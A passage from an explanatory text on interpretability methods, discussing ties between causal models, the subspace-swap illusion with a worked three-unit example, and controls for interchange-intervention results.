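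Much of this variety is harmless. A variable for "A and B" can always be replaced by one for "not both A and B" if the next rule changes to match. A causal model with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 versions that differ only in this way. Zaghw and colleagues show that two causal models on the same blocks are relabellings of each other if they group the activations identically. Other causal models tie because they describe the same computation in more or less detail, like the equality models with one and two variables. A network may also store the same variable in two places.

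Ties matter only when the tied causal models have different steps, such as when one computes X + Y first and the other computes Y + Z first. Even these ties are arguably acceptable. If an explanation only has to predict what the network does and help people change it, two explanations that do this equally well are both good enough. Physicists and engineers often use several models of one system without asking which is the real one.

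The two hypotheses may tie only on the swaps that somebody tried. Suppose the three-number network has a later layer that stores X + Y as one number. Swaps of Y + Z would fail at that layer, and the two hypotheses would lead to different predictions about which sums go wrong if someone damages it. So the practical answer works for predictions similar to those already tested. For anything else, it's better to report that several causal models remain than to pick the most familiar one.

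### A swap through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They argued that a swap along a subspace can change the network's answer by activating a parallel pathway, making the subspace appear to control a feature that the network normally handles elsewhere.

A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. It takes a number x and should output the same number:

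H1 = x

H2 = 0

H3 = x

output = 2·H2 + H3

The output doesn't depend on H1, so H1 contains x without affecting anything. H2 could affect the output but is always zero. All of the actual work goes through H3. With a base of 3 and a source of 7, swaps have these results:

| What the swap copies | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 7, 0, 3 | 3 |
| H2 | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| H3 | 3, 0, 7 | 7 |
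| The direction halfway between H1 and H2 | 5, 2, 3 | 7 |

The last row shows the illusion. Swapping H1 or H2 alone has no effect, but swapping along the direction between them passes the test perfectly. H1 is 4 higher in the source than in the base, and the swap adds half of this difference, 2, to each unit. H2 is now 2, and since the network doubles it, the output rises by 4. This works for every base and source, so testing new inputs wouldn't expose the problem. Banning non-linear maps wouldn't prevent it either.

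Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 to that paper, which Geiger had also co-written. They argued that the illusions found in practice may be artefacts of how the search was trained and evaluated, and that the definition of an illusion also covers some explanations most people would accept. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, the dispute also depends on what one means by a cause.

If X causes Y whenever some intervention on X changes Y, then the halfway direction causes the output. But H2 plays no part in ordinary runs, so a researcher who wants to know how the network gets from x to its output in those runs has learned something false. Both sides can therefore be right about the example. The objection is serious for claims about the network's algorithm, but much less so if the goal is only to control the output.

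Muratore and Mathis give an example of that second aim. They trained a subspace both to find a variable and to control it, then edited the subspace to produce particular answers without copying anything from a source input. The model gave the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases, and these edits worked better than copying from real inputs at the same place. An edit that outperforms real activations is useful for steering a model, but its success can't show that the model ordinarily represents the variable that way.

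Checking whether a swap produces activations that no input would produce is not a reliable way to catch unused pathways. In the example, ordinary activations always have the form (x, 0, x). Neither (5, 2, 3) nor (3, 0, 7) has this form, although (3, 0, 7) comes from swapping the unit that the network actually uses. It is also slightly further from the nearest ordinary state, at a distance of 2.8 compared with 2.4. Almost any swap that changes only one part of a network produces an unusual combination, so distance is at best a warning. Muratore and Mathis note that with a linear map one can at least compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps make.

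A more specific check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step, then repeat the swap. Here that part is H1. Removing it leaves only H2, and swapping H2 does nothing. If the search had found H3, there would be nothing to remove and the swap would still work. The check is exact only when the next step is linear. In the residual stream, many later layers use the same activations non-linearly, and it's often unclear which directions have no effect on any of them.

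### Controls for a high score

None of these problems makes interchange interventions useless, but each calls for a different control.

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on an untrained copy of the network | A map that creates the behaviour by itself | A wrong causal model of the trained network |
| Train a new map on random labels | A search that can fit almost anything | A wrong causal model that follows real patterns in the task |
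| Test on new names, numbers or wording | Memorised inputs | Unused pathways |
| Search for rival causal models | Ties between explanations | Rivals that nobody thought of |
| Try simple maps before flexible ones | Computation inside the map | Sums, which a rotation can compute |
| Remove what the next step ignores | Unused pathways | Anything after a non-linear step |

The search on the untrained copy needs the same map, number of directions and amount of training as the search on the trained network, since a weaker search would make the comparison look better than it is. If the untrained copy also scores high, the trained network's score is no longer evidence for the causal model, though the result may still be right. Something else then has to separate the two networks. In the Pythia experiment, both scored 100% until the names changed.

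In a random-label control, the researcher keeps the inputs but gives each one an arbitrary value of the variable, then trains a new map to produce the answers those values imply. If the new map scores almost as well as the one trained on the real variable, the search for a map had too much freedom. This control is stricter than the one in the agreement experiments, which tested an existing map on unrelated words.

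Testing several limits on the complexity of the map φ is more informative than testing only one. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer φ worked before any training, while one- and two-layer versions reached 100% only as training went on. The complexity φ needs can therefore change even when the best score doesn't. A researcher can start with single neurons, then try rotations and small non-linear maps, and report the score of an untrained copy of the model at each step.

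Researchers should test rival causal models with the same search they use for the model they favour, and the trivial model should be one of the rivals. A middling score on its own can look like partial support, as it might have for the trivial model that Li and colleagues tested first. In the network trained to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", the wrong formula scored about 75% with a rotation. But the right formula scored about 100% at the same layer, and we can tell which formula the network had learned only by comparing the two scores.
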